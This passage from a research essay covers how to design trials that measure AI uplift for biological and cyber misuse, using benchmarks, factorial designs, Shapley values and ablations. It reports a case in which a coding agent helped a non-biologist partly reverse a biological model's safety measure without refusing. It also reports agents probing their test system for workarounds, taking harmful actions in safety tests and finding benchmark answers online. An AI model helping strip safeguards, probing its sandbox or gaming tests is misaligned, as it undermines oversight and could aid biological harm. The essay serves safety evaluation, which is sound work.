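Experts had one hour for the planning task, which may have hurt their score. Seven of them had used similar tools before, and they averaged 0.94 at operating the design tool, against 0.72 for the other four. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity with the tools matters. They may be right, but the lower average has a margin of error of 0.24, and these figures would also fit a group in which three people scored slightly above 0.94 and one failed completely.

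A model can score well on separate steps and still be unlikely to complete the whole project. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole sequence, which gives under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Even this estimate assumes that the model starts each step with the right answers to earlier ones, which the researchers supplied.

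A person working with the agent could probably do much better than 3%. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, averaged 0.48 at operating the design tool, but 0.96 after the researchers excluded runs that it had stopped early. A user with no training could have told it to continue those runs.

Lee and colleagues at RAND noticed the same thing in a newer set of models. They first asked seven agents which tool suits which purpose. When the questions gave no context, six of the seven scored above 80% in the multiple-choice format. Scores fell to roughly 30–70% when the questions described a design project, partly because the models refused more often, although the two sets also contained different questions. The agents then tried to operate two design tools, and many succeeded often but not every time. Many failures came from a single mistake in an otherwise sensible attempt, which a careful user might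 have caught without knowing the tool.

The same researchers varied the amount of biological detail in their instructions to imitate users with more expertise. More detail didn't reliably help. If the same is true of real users, biological knowledge may be less useful to someone directing an agent than the patience to check its work.

Agents can also handle ordinary scientific software. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) tests them on multi-step analyses, and *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has them design pieces of DNA and write code for a laboratory robot. Experts given up to five hours per task averaged 0.33 on the DNA task and 0.20 on the robot task. Every agent tested beat the median expert on both.

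The Scale AI and SecureBio study comes closest to a human trial of such software. On the DNA task from *ABC-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues report an average score of 0.778 for novices with language models and 0.167 for novices without them, the largest gap in the study. The assisted novices also scored more than twice as high as the experts tested by Liu and colleagues. But these novices could all program in Python, the samples were small, and the task needed ordinary code rather than a design tool.

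Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, using protein design and bioinformatics tools without human help, matched or beat skilled human operators in one drug design example. SecureBio's scores for older models therefore probably understate what the best agents can do now.

### GovAI's case study

An agent could do more to help than operate a design tool. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an April 2026 analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black on GovAI's research blog, describes how an agent could also remove a tool's safeguards or build a new tool. The analysis includes a small experiment on removing safeguards.

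Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend in March using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to undo a safety measure in a public biological model. The model's developers had kept certain data out of its training so that it would perform poorly on dangerous material. Black, an expert, had already shown that others could partly reverse this, so the experiment tested whether an agent would let someone without his expertise do the same.

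The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next letter of a sequence. A model guessing at random among the four letters of DNA would score 4. On the data used to modify the model, median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44. That drop is clear, but a model can improve on data it has already seen by memorising it. On a smaller set of similar data that the model had not seen, perplexity fell from 3.60 to 3.09, and chance could explain this drop (p = 0.10). The work cost about $760, and Claude Code never refused or asked what the work was for.

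Black's original work had taken several weeks, but comparing this with a weekend is unfair, as Righetti and colleagues acknowledge, because Lukosiute and the agent could use relevant code that other researchers had published after Black's work. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how far the same engineer would have got with that code and no agent. Righetti and colleagues still think the agent almost certainly made the task easier, because they saw it do all the hard parts. That seems likely, but one person's weekend is not enough evidence to tell how much easier the task became.

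The case study also describes a type of attacker that most biology trials leave out. Lukosiute was a novice in biology but not in AI, and a trial that recruits people with no technical skills would provide little evidence about what someone like her could do. Righetti and colleagues want developers to test whether their models help people modify and build design tools as well as use them. They are less sure how much harm this could do, since a shortage of good data may hold back new tools more than a shortage of programmers. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million, while collecting the protein data behind it cost about $12 billion.

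### Whether participants would use the tools

A sceptic could accept all of this and still leave design tools out of a trial with human participants, because novices may never open them. Someone trying to reproduce a known threat may not need a new protein, and a participant with six hours to write a plan is unlikely to spend them installing unfamiliar software. Adding a tool that hardly anyone uses will barely change the results, however powerful the tool is.

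Time is a problem even for trained people. Cai and colleagues gave their experts four hours to operate one design tool that was already installed, and those who had no experience with such tools complained more often of time pressure. Novices would need longer to learn, and if a trial ended too soon, it would appear to show that the software made no difference when in fact nobody had learned to use it.

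Agents weaken both objections, because a participant who can have an agent run the software doesn't have to learn it. If participants can use agents, the trial should record whether the agent used a design tool, even if the participant never mentioned one. It should also include people who have some reason to want the tools. Lee and colleagues have in mind a person with a life sciences background who has never specialised in this software, who is a more plausible user than a complete beginner.

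Researchers can save time by installing everything beforehand, as Cai and Lee both did for their agents. But people also want help with installation, so doing it for them removes an obstacle that the tested model might have helped them overcome, and the study will probably underestimate uplift. Leaving the tools uninstalled is more realistic if the trial is long enough. In a short trial, researchers could install them and state that the estimate excludes help with setup.

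Cai and colleagues propose an experiment that has not yet been done. People with different levels of skill, from novices to experts who have not used these tools, would attempt the benchmark's tasks with and without language models.

### Hazards of running and publishing the study

A written plan can contain mistakes that make it harmless, and much of it may come from published papers, but a participant with a design tool can produce something new. The researchers then have to decide who may see the files, where to store them and whether anyone should check that the designs work. They may also have taught participants a skill with dangerous uses.

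Harmless substitutes reduce the danger. For one of their tests, Lee and colleagues used green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein familiar from biology teaching, and scored whether the agents followed a sensible procedure rather than whether the new protein would work. Liu and colleagues ran laboratory experiments with a commercial kit and its harmless sample DNA. An OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a robot, a human assistant passed back any error messages, and all three experiments succeeded.

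A proxy is useful only if it resembles the real task in the ways that matter. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 generally attempted the fluorescent protein task, but when Lee and colleagues substituted a viral protein, the models refused or their content filters stopped them. The agents that attempted the viral version did worse as the instructions became more detailed, whereas the most detailed instructions helped with the fluorescent version. A study that used only the harmless protein would have overestimated how much help the public versions of these models give and missed a difference in difficulty. Developers can avoid refusals by testing a version trained not to refuse, but they still need evidence that the proxy is about as hard as the real task.

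Outside reviewers can help decide what is safe to do and to publish. An ethics board approved the protocol for the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and a separate advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. Two funders had seats on the advisory board, so it was not fully independent. Righetti and colleagues sent their draft to AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication, for example by up to 90 days. They also chose a model that other public models already outperformed, so that success would not add to the danger.

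Cai and colleagues did not disclose the pathogen, the property that the agents had to change or the scoring method. Lee and colleagues withheld their test questions and the viral designs. Both decisions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from repeating the tests or judging how hard they were. RAND plans to publish summaries from its observatory of biological tools and share detailed assessments with trusted governments. Researchers could similarly publish a trial's design, sample size and success rates, and let approved reviewers check the tasks.

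Another option is to restrict access to the tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a system for this, and Righetti and colleagues favour checking the identity of people who want the most powerful tools. If a tool is available only to verified scientists, a trial about novices can reasonably omit it. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may become able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software.

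Using experts as testers makes some studies safer, because they already know the tools and so learn less from the study. Experts also need less time, but there aren't many of them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Experts also can't show what the tools would do for someone who has never used them.

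It is also hard to tell what produced a good result. When Lee and colleagues examined three of the fluorescent protein designs, some parts important to the protein's function had survived. The agent may have chosen to keep them, the design tool may have predicted them by itself, or they may have survived by chance. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) recommends withholding full credit for a correct answer if the agent never used the required tools. That rule suits a benchmark, where using the tool is part of the test. In an uplift trial, researchers should still count the success and record how it happened, because an attacker who reached the answer without the tool would be just as dangerous.

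### Software for one arm or both

Researchers who include specialised software have to decide who gets it. Call the software S, the ordinary toolkit B and the tested model M. If both arms get the software, the trial measures U(M | B+S), the uplift of M for people who already have it. If only the treatment arm gets it, the result is

$$E[Y(B+S+M)] - E[Y(B)] = U(M \mid B+S) + U(S \mid B)$$

The last term is what the software would have added without M. A study that reports the total as M's uplift wrongly attributes the software's contribution to M.

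Giving both arms the same software leaves the measured uplift unchanged only if the software doesn't change how much M helps. Otherwise, the difference between the arms includes the interaction between M and the software. The invented figures below add a group of experts to the novices from the earlier example.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with search | 20% | 30% |
| Success with search and software | 22% | 60% |
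| Success with search and M | 50% | 40% |
| Success with search, software and M | 65% | 68% |
| **Uplift if neither arm has the software** | 30 points | 10 points |
| **Uplift if both arms have it** | 43 points | 8 points |
| **Apparent uplift if only the treatment arm has it** | 45 points | 38 points |

For novices, giving the software only to the treatment arm makes little difference to the estimated uplift, because they can hardly use it without M. Leaving the software out of both arms is a bigger mistake, as it hides 13 points of uplift. For experts, withholding it from only the control arm is the bigger mistake. They can already use the software without M, so this makes an uplift of 8 points look like 38.

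If attackers can already get the software, both arms should have it. Any interaction between the software and M is then a real consequence of releasing M, so the estimate should include it. If a developer bundles the software with M, control participants should still have any part of the bundle that is freely available elsewhere, in the form in which they would normally find it. The trial's estimate of the product's uplift then includes the convenience of the bundle, but not what the free software provides on its own.

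### The comparison with cybersecurity

Specialised software is easier to include in cybersecurity studies. Researchers can give every participant the same virtual computer with standard security tools installed, and let them attack a practice network that is cut off from the internet. A computer can check whether they succeeded, and the exercise needn't produce anything that works outside the practice network. Many of the tools are free and defenders use them every day, so providing them rarely adds much risk.

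Even when both arms have the tools, the tools aren't equally useful to everyone. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, describe complex sets of tools as a steep barrier for novices in hacking competitions, and note that agents might lower it by coordinating the work. If an agent can do that, M may help more when the tools are present, and the same might be true in biology.

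RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for Britain's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reports that the uplift was not statistically significant and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges. It also compared agents with humans and concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without expertise.

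The follow-up used better models and had agents do the work instead of people, so the two results don't contradict each other. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it does show how quickly a trial of people using AI can become a poor guide to what the same people could achieve by delegating to an agent. A biology trial that gives participants a chatbot but no way to run software could go out of date for the same reason.

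### Which software suits which threat model

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separates two biological and chemical risks. The first is that a model helps someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second is that it replaces the rare experts needed to make a new one. Design tools are more useful for making a new weapon, so studies of the two risks should give testers different toolkits. The table adds three other kinds of attacker. In every row, only the treatment arm gets the tested model.

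| Attacker | Software for both arms | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Novice copying a known threat | Web search and ordinary programs, with free design tools allowed but not installed | Novices |
| Life scientist new to design tools | Design tools, scientific software and somewhere to run code | Biologists without computational training |
| Well-funded team seeking something new | A full professional toolkit | Experts who already use the tools, working on a harmless proxy |
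| AI engineer with no biology training | Programming tools, computing power and open-weight biological models | Engineers, in a private study |
| Low-skilled hacker | Standard security tools, already installed | People with basic computing skills |

Leaving design tools out of a trial about novices and known threats loses little and avoids most of the extra hazard, but it is much harder to defend in a trial about well-funded teams. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help such teams, and was less certain than with earlier models that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons. These teams would already have professional software, so the control group should have it too.

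Life scientists are the most informative participants for testing whether a language model makes design tools usable, because they know enough biology to recognise a useful result but would have to rely on the model to operate the software. Researchers could run such a trial on a harmless protein, installing the same tools for both groups and giving only one group an AI agent.

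## Separating one model's contribution by adding and removing tools

If both groups in a trial have the same software and only one has the AI model, the trial measures what the model adds to that software. It can't show whether the model would add more or less to a different toolkit. To find that out, researchers have to vary at least two tools independently.

### Four arms instead of two

The smallest study that can separate one model's contribution has a 2 by 2 factorial design, which tests every combination of two tools being present or absent. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four arms, which provide the basic toolkit B, B with an outside model N, B with the tested model M, or B with both models. Nothing else should differ between the arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against bundling AI with a better interface,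 and recommends giving people without AI a placeholder with the same layout. In a four-arm trial, researchers could put both models behind one interface and switch on only those assigned to each arm.

The invented success rates below are for two different tasks.

| Toolkit | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tools | 10% | 10% |
| Basic tools and outside model N | 25% | 12% |
| Basic tools and tested model M | 30% | 14% |
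| Basic tools and both models | 35% | 40% |

On task 1, M adds 20 percentage points for people who have only the basic tools, but 10 for people who already have N. On task 2, it adds 4 points to the basic tools and 28 once people have N. These gains are M's marginal contributions, and the difference between them is the interaction:

$$I = U(M \mid B+N) - U(M \mid B) = E[Y(B+M+N)] - E[Y(B+M)] - E[Y(B+N)] + E[Y(B)]$$

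The right-hand side is the success rate with both models, minus the rate with each model alone, plus the rate with neither. This is 35 − 30 − 25 + 10 = −10 points for task 1 and 40 − 14 − 12 + 10 = +24 points for task 2. Swapping the two models doesn't change the result, so N's contribution changes by the same amount when people also have M.

A negative interaction means the models are partial substitutes, perhaps because the task has one hard step that either model can explain. A positive interaction means they are complements, as when M can plan the work but refuses a part that N will do. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B were complements in the code experiment by Jones and colleagues. Opus alone scored zero, and an automated attack with no model would also have scored zero, so the whole 39-point gain from adding Opus to Llama was interaction.

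A two-arm trial with only the basic tools would have given a badly wrong estimate of M's uplift on task 2, 4 points. If N is already public, the developer could need only a different pair of arms, N alone and both models, because comparing them shows what releasing M would add. The other two arms show how much that answer depends on N and provide the comparison with older tools that a fixed baseline requires.

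### What a negative interaction can mean

Whether two tools count as complements can depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose the success rate were 10% without either model, 20% with M or N alone, and 35% with both. M would add 10 points without N and 15 with it, which makes the models complements. But M would double the success rate without N and multiply it by only 1.75 with N, which makes them substitutes. As with uplift itself, the difference in points is usually the better guide for a decision about harm.

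A negative interaction also doesn't prove that two tools do the same job, because the task may leave no room for further improvement. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on office work in mock versions of Gmail, Slack and similar services. They varied two kinds of written help: guides to each service's commands, and a list of ten general rules for working carefully. The table shows how often two models completed ordinary tasks in the same scaffold, OpenClaw.

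| Help given | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Guides only | 58% | 22% |
| Rules only | 58% | 26% |
| Both | 56% | 39% |
| Interaction | −60 points | −9 points |

For the weaker Flash-Lite, the effects roughly add up, and chance could explain the interaction. For Sonnet, either kind of help alone works as well as both together. Because the guides and the rules contain quite different information, Li and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, with the remaining tasks too hard for Sonnet however much help it had. On a harder or better graded set of tasks, the same two documents might be complements.

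The interaction can also differ between outcomes in the same experiment. When Flash-Lite ran in another scaffold, Gemini CLI, it took harmful actions in 48% of safety tests with the guides alone, 13% with the rules alone and 33% with both. The guides made it better able to do damage, and the rules partly restrained it. A misuse trial that measures both technical quality and the chance of avoiding detection should therefore calculate the interaction separately for each.

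### Sharing the credit between tools

On task 1, the two models together raise success by 25 points. M gets credit for 20 of those points if testers add it first, but only 10 if they add it last. The Shapley value averages a tool's contribution over all possible orders of adding the tools. M gets 15 points (the average of 20 and 10) and N gets 10 (the average of 15 and 5), which add up to the full 25. On task 2, M gets 16 and N gets 14.

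With more tools, the calculation needs the success rate for every combination. If there are n tools and S stands for any selection of the others, M's Shapley value is

$$\phi_M = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; U(M \mid B+S)$$

where |S| is the number of tools in the selection. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those tools come before M.

Shapley proposed the value in 1953 to divide a cooperating group's winnings, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the only fair rule for doing so. The shares add up to the joint gain, two tools with identical effects get identical shares, and a tool that never changes the result gets nothing. These properties are attractive when the contributors have no natural order. For instance, a regulator who wanted several developers to share the cost of new defences would have no good reason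 to treat one as having arrived last.

In a release decision, the order is fixed because people already have N and don't yet have M. The developer needs to know that releasing M would add 10 points on task 1 or 28 on task 2. The Shapley values for the two tasks are almost the same, at 15 and 16, so both would pass a safety threshold of 20 points, even though the gain on task 2 exceeds it.

The Shapley value also depends on which tools the researchers list. Suppose somebody publishes an exact copy of N, which adds nothing for anyone who has the original. M's Shapley value on task 1 falls from 15 points to 13.3, because M now comes after some version of N in more of the orders. With nine identical versions of N, it falls to 11. The effect of releasing M stays at 10 points. A developer could therefore reduce its model's apparent responsibility by listing more of its rivals' products, unless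 someone fixed the list beforehand.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, as exact Shapley values require. The components were planning instructions, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. When a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions that drew on several documents, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1. Planning had a value of −0.029, so it made the agent worse on average.

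On school mathematics problems, reflection had a Shapley value of +0.065, but adding it to an agent that had only tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33%. Someone who already had an agent with tools would care about that 11-point gain. The Shapley value is lower partly because it includes the effect of adding reflection to combinations that few people would choose.

Each extra component doubles the number of combinations to test, so ten components would need 1,024. *AgentSHAP* (2025), a method for crediting an agent's individual tools, estimates Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and reports that modules with high values bring predictable gains when combined. But adding components does not always help, since in every setting Liu tested, some smaller selection did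 at least as well as all five together. In ten repeated runs on the document questions, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and the full set averaged 0.177.

### Removing a tool or replacing it

In an ablation, researchers start with a toolkit that already succeeds, remove one component, and measure how far performance falls. This takes one extra arm per tool, far fewer arms than a full factorial design. According to Liu, earlier research on agent scaffolds only removed components one at a time.

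Each tool's effect depends on which other tools remain. On task 1, removing M from the full toolkit reduces performance by 10 points and removing N reduces it by 5, for a total of 15, although the two models together add 25. On task 2, the losses are 28 and 26, for a total of 54, although the models together add 30. Treating these losses as shares of the joint gain therefore understates the contribution of substitutes and overstates that of complements.

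Removing one tool at a time can hide the contribution of tools that substitute for each other. In *ClawsBench*, Sonnet's success rate was 56% with both the guides and the rules, 58% without the guides, and 58% without the rules. Those results alone would suggest that neither document mattered, but with neither, Sonnet completed nothing. In a misuse study, two chatbots that can each supply the same missing knowledge would likewise look equally harmless. Researchers can address this by removing suspected substitutes together as well as separately, but they have to suspect them first, and ten tools make 45 possible pairs.

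Researchers can also replace M with N instead of removing it. For an AI agent, this is often the only option, because the scaffold can't run without some model. The table compares the methods on the two invented tasks.

| Method | M's effect on task 1 | M's effect on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add M to the basic tools | 20 points | 4 points |
| Remove M from the full toolkit | 10 points | 28 points |
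| Average the two (Shapley value) | 15 points | 16 points |
| Use M in place of N | 5 points | 2 points |

Replacing one model with another is the right test for an attacker who will use only one model and wants the best. It misses any gain from using two together, which accounts for nearly all of the danger on task 2. In Anthropic's three-arm trial, people had the internet, an older Claude model or a newer one. This design allows the older and newer models to be compared this way, but no arm had both.

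### Testing only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the possible combinations. With M, N and specialised software S, a full factorial needs eight arms. A half fraction could use four: M alone, N alone, S alone, and all three together. Each tool is present in two arms and absent from two, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing the average results with and without it.

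The smaller study relies on an assumption about interactions. Suppose that M is useless, and that 40% of people succeed if they have both N and S, while 10% succeed otherwise. The two arms with M have success rates of 10% and 40%, which average 25%. The two arms without M both have 10%. M therefore appears to add 15 points, although N and S together produced the whole gain. The design gives M's effect and the interaction between N and S the same estimate, which statisticians call aliasing.

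This is less of a problem in larger designs. With five tools, 16 well-chosen arms out of 32 can separate every single-tool effect and every two-tool interaction, provided that interactions among three or more tools are negligible. That assumption may not hold, as Liu found tentative signs of a three-way interaction of +0.175 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.352). Fractional designs are useful for finding which of many tools to study further, but a poor choice when the study's main purpose is to test a suspected interaction.

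Researchers also use partial designs to save money. Li and colleagues ran all four combinations of guides and rules for five of their eleven pairings of a model with a scaffold. For five others, including those with the expensive Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, they tested only the combinations with neither or both. Those results show the joint gain (63 points for Opus in OpenClaw) but not how much of it came from the guides and how much from the rules.

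### Experiments that cross models with scaffolds

Large factorial designs are feasible when no people take part. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested all 96 combinations of six models, four deployment configurations and four safety benchmarks. It could detect a fall of about 6 percentage points within a single combination. The provider answered some requests with the wrong version of Gemini, so the study discarded 2,000 records.

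Crossing models with scaffolds is necessary because most comparisons of agents change both at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the better result. Scaffolds differ a great deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that one agent gives its model no tools and another gives it 35.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than one scaffold on several of them. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. On Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Testing with only one of these scaffolds would therefore have understated the performance of one company's models.

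Scaffolds built for one benchmark also tended to beat a general-purpose one. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks. A developer who tested a model only in the general-purpose scaffold would usually have underestimated what the model could do. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

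Kapoor and colleagues also compare two agents on Online Mind2Web whose costs differed ninefold and whose accuracy differed by two percentage points. They present the cost gap as an effect of the scaffold, but the cheaper agent combined SeeAct with GPT-5, and the more expensive one combined BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4. Because both the scaffold and the model differed, this example can't show what the scaffold contributed.

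*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later version of the same leaderboard, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models (the same model at two reasoning settings counts as two). It estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. Across the nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

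Testing more tasks can't close that gap. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

Here σ²_M is the variation from lasting differences between models, σ²_MA is the variation from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. If the two variations are equal, the figure can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, however many tasks the study includes, but it can reach 0.8 with four. On Online Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise the figure only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, the measured agreement between scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

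Other evidence suggests that rankings are more stable than this. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) summarises a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Changing the scaffold left the models' order stable but made absolute scores harder to predict. Hardy and colleagues agree that absolute scores are less reliable than rankings. Absolute scores matter more than rankings for misuse research, because a safety threshold concerns how often people succeed.

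Part of a scaffold's influence comes from what it supplies by default. Without the guides or the rules, GPT-5.4 completed 1% of ordinary tasks in OpenClaw and 30% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, which already describes its tools to the model. With both documents, the rates were 53% and 59%, so the gap between the scaffolds shrank from 29 percentage points to 6.

A complete factorial design can measure an interaction between tools, but it can't attribute the interaction to any one of them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran three models on CORE-Bench, each in three of four scaffolds, and found that the scaffold changed how an agent worked as well as how often it succeeded. Agents in one scaffold repaired problems directly 82% of the time, compared with 49% in another. The paper concludes that the effects of the scaffold and the model are "not cleanly separable", since the scaffold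 limits the available approaches and the model determines how well the agent carries them out.

### Taking away search and code execution

The effect of tool use as a whole can be simple to measure by ablation. In Liu's experiment on the document questions, combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043. The effect of a single tool, such as web search or code execution, is harder to isolate. An agent that can run code on a connected computer can download web pages without a search tool, so a researcher who removes only the search tool may find little effect and wrongly conclude that the web didn't matter. Cutting the network connection is a better test because it also blocks this route. All six models in *ClawsBench* looked for similar workarounds, probing the test system for other ways to reach its services and data, although none broke out of it.

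Removing a tool may also make no difference because the agent never called it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) crossed seven scaffolds, five models and two ways of connecting tools on one software task. In its logs, the tools agents called often differed from the tools they had. A removal that changes nothing could therefore mean that the tool is useless, that another tool can replace it, or that the agent overlooked it. Testers can check the logs to see whether the agent called the tool, and use a factorial design to find out whether another tool can replace it.

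Tools can raise benchmark scores in ways that would not help an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of agents finding a web research benchmark's answers online. They also discarded a customer-service scaffold because its built-in examples included test questions. In either case, an ablation would have shown a large contribution from the tool that disappears outside the benchmark.

### From agents to people

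None of the human misuse studies described so far ran all four arms, and there may be no published study that did. Developers and governments keep some of these studies private, so an unpublished one may exist. The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues had three groups but only two toolkits, one with the model and one without. Lee and colleagues at RAND crossed seven models with two scaffolds on biological design tools, but without human users.

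The obvious reason is that a four-arm study needs more participants than a two-arm one. By the guidelines' estimate, testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to test a single tool's effect. A study with 110 people, the median size among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, would have only about 27 in each of four arms.

Researchers can't apply the interactions they measure with agents directly to people, because a program decides which model handles each part of an automated task, while a person has to work that out. Suppose agents reach the 40% on task 2 because their scaffold sends the planning to M and the rest to N. Novices who don't know to divide the work might reach only 15% with both models. If their other success rates matched the agents', the interaction would be −1 point instead of +24.

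Human trials partly support this worry, since the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models alone. In the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants' total use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). An arm labelled "both models" would in practice include people who used both, one or neither.

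An interaction that is large for agents can also be smaller for people. If one program produces files in the wrong format for another, a person may fix the file and carry on. Factorial experiments run with agents are therefore more useful for choosing which combinations to try with people than for predicting how large the effect will be.

When four arms are too expensive, a developer can often leave out the one with M but not N, because few attackers will lack N once it is public. On task 1, the success rates in the remaining arms are 10% with the older tools alone, 25% with N added, and 35% with both models added. M therefore adds 10 points to what people already have, and the two models together add 25 points to the older tools. A developer can report both figures, but neither is M's own effect on the older tools, which is needed to tell whether the models are substitutes.

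## Tracing success to single steps with logged work

Most studies with human participants can't include an arm for every combination of tools. Researchers can learn more from the arms they have by recording how participants work, then identifying which steps delayed them and where they got help. These records can suggest why a trial came out as it did, but they can't replace random assignment.

### What to record

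*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists what almost every log of an AI system contains: the user's messages, the model's replies and its tool calls. Logs usually also include timestamps, token counts and model names, and some include the model's written reasoning. A study of people also needs other records, because participants read web pages, edit files and work away from the keyboard.

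| Record | What researchers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | What a person asked each model and what came back | Whether the person believed the answer |
| Searches and pages opened | Where help came from outside the models | How much of a page the person read |
| Saved versions of files | Which answer went into the work | The source of a passage that someone retyped |
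| Timestamps | Whether help came before or after a change in the work | Thinking away from the screen |
| Interim answers | When a person first had the right answer | Why the person changed it |
| Notebooks and test results | What the person actually did | Anything the person forgot to write down |

Zhang and colleagues collected interim answers of this kind by asking for people's best guesses every half hour. A drawback is that asking may make people check their work more often than they otherwise would.

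Reading the logs is a good way to find possible explanations, but *Seven simple steps* warns that it isn't rigorous evidence without systematic statistical analysis. A researcher with thousands of messages to search can find a striking exchange to support almost any account of what happened.

### Dividing the work before seeing the data

Researchers should define the steps before they look at the results. Otherwise they could unintentionally draw the boundaries where the study arms happen to differ. Each step needs a recognisable start and end, and a test of success that doesn't depend on who is judging.

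In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues divided a three-day pilot task so that each of the first two days ended with a visible result. They recommend judging performance by instrument readings or completion times rather than by an observer's opinion that someone did well. They also advise observers to write down how people use the AI and not to guess what those people are thinking.

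Dividing a task into smaller steps gives more detail about each participant but doesn't increase the number of participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a task with either the developer's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders scored the plans against 14 indicators. One Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's combined score, so the group's average mostly reflects one person's plan.

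### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports the largest attempt to follow novices through a laboratory task. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial over eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques.

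The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People with model access could switch between companies or use several models at once, and the companies' safety classifiers were off. For the internet-only group, filters on the devices and the network blocked known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

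Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made a dangerous virus or completed one project from start to finish. Participants were given goals and unlimited attempts, but no instructions. Two coordinators collected the samples and intermixed the two arms' samples, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

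The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

| Task | Internet | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet arm and four in the AI arm completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 62.5%).

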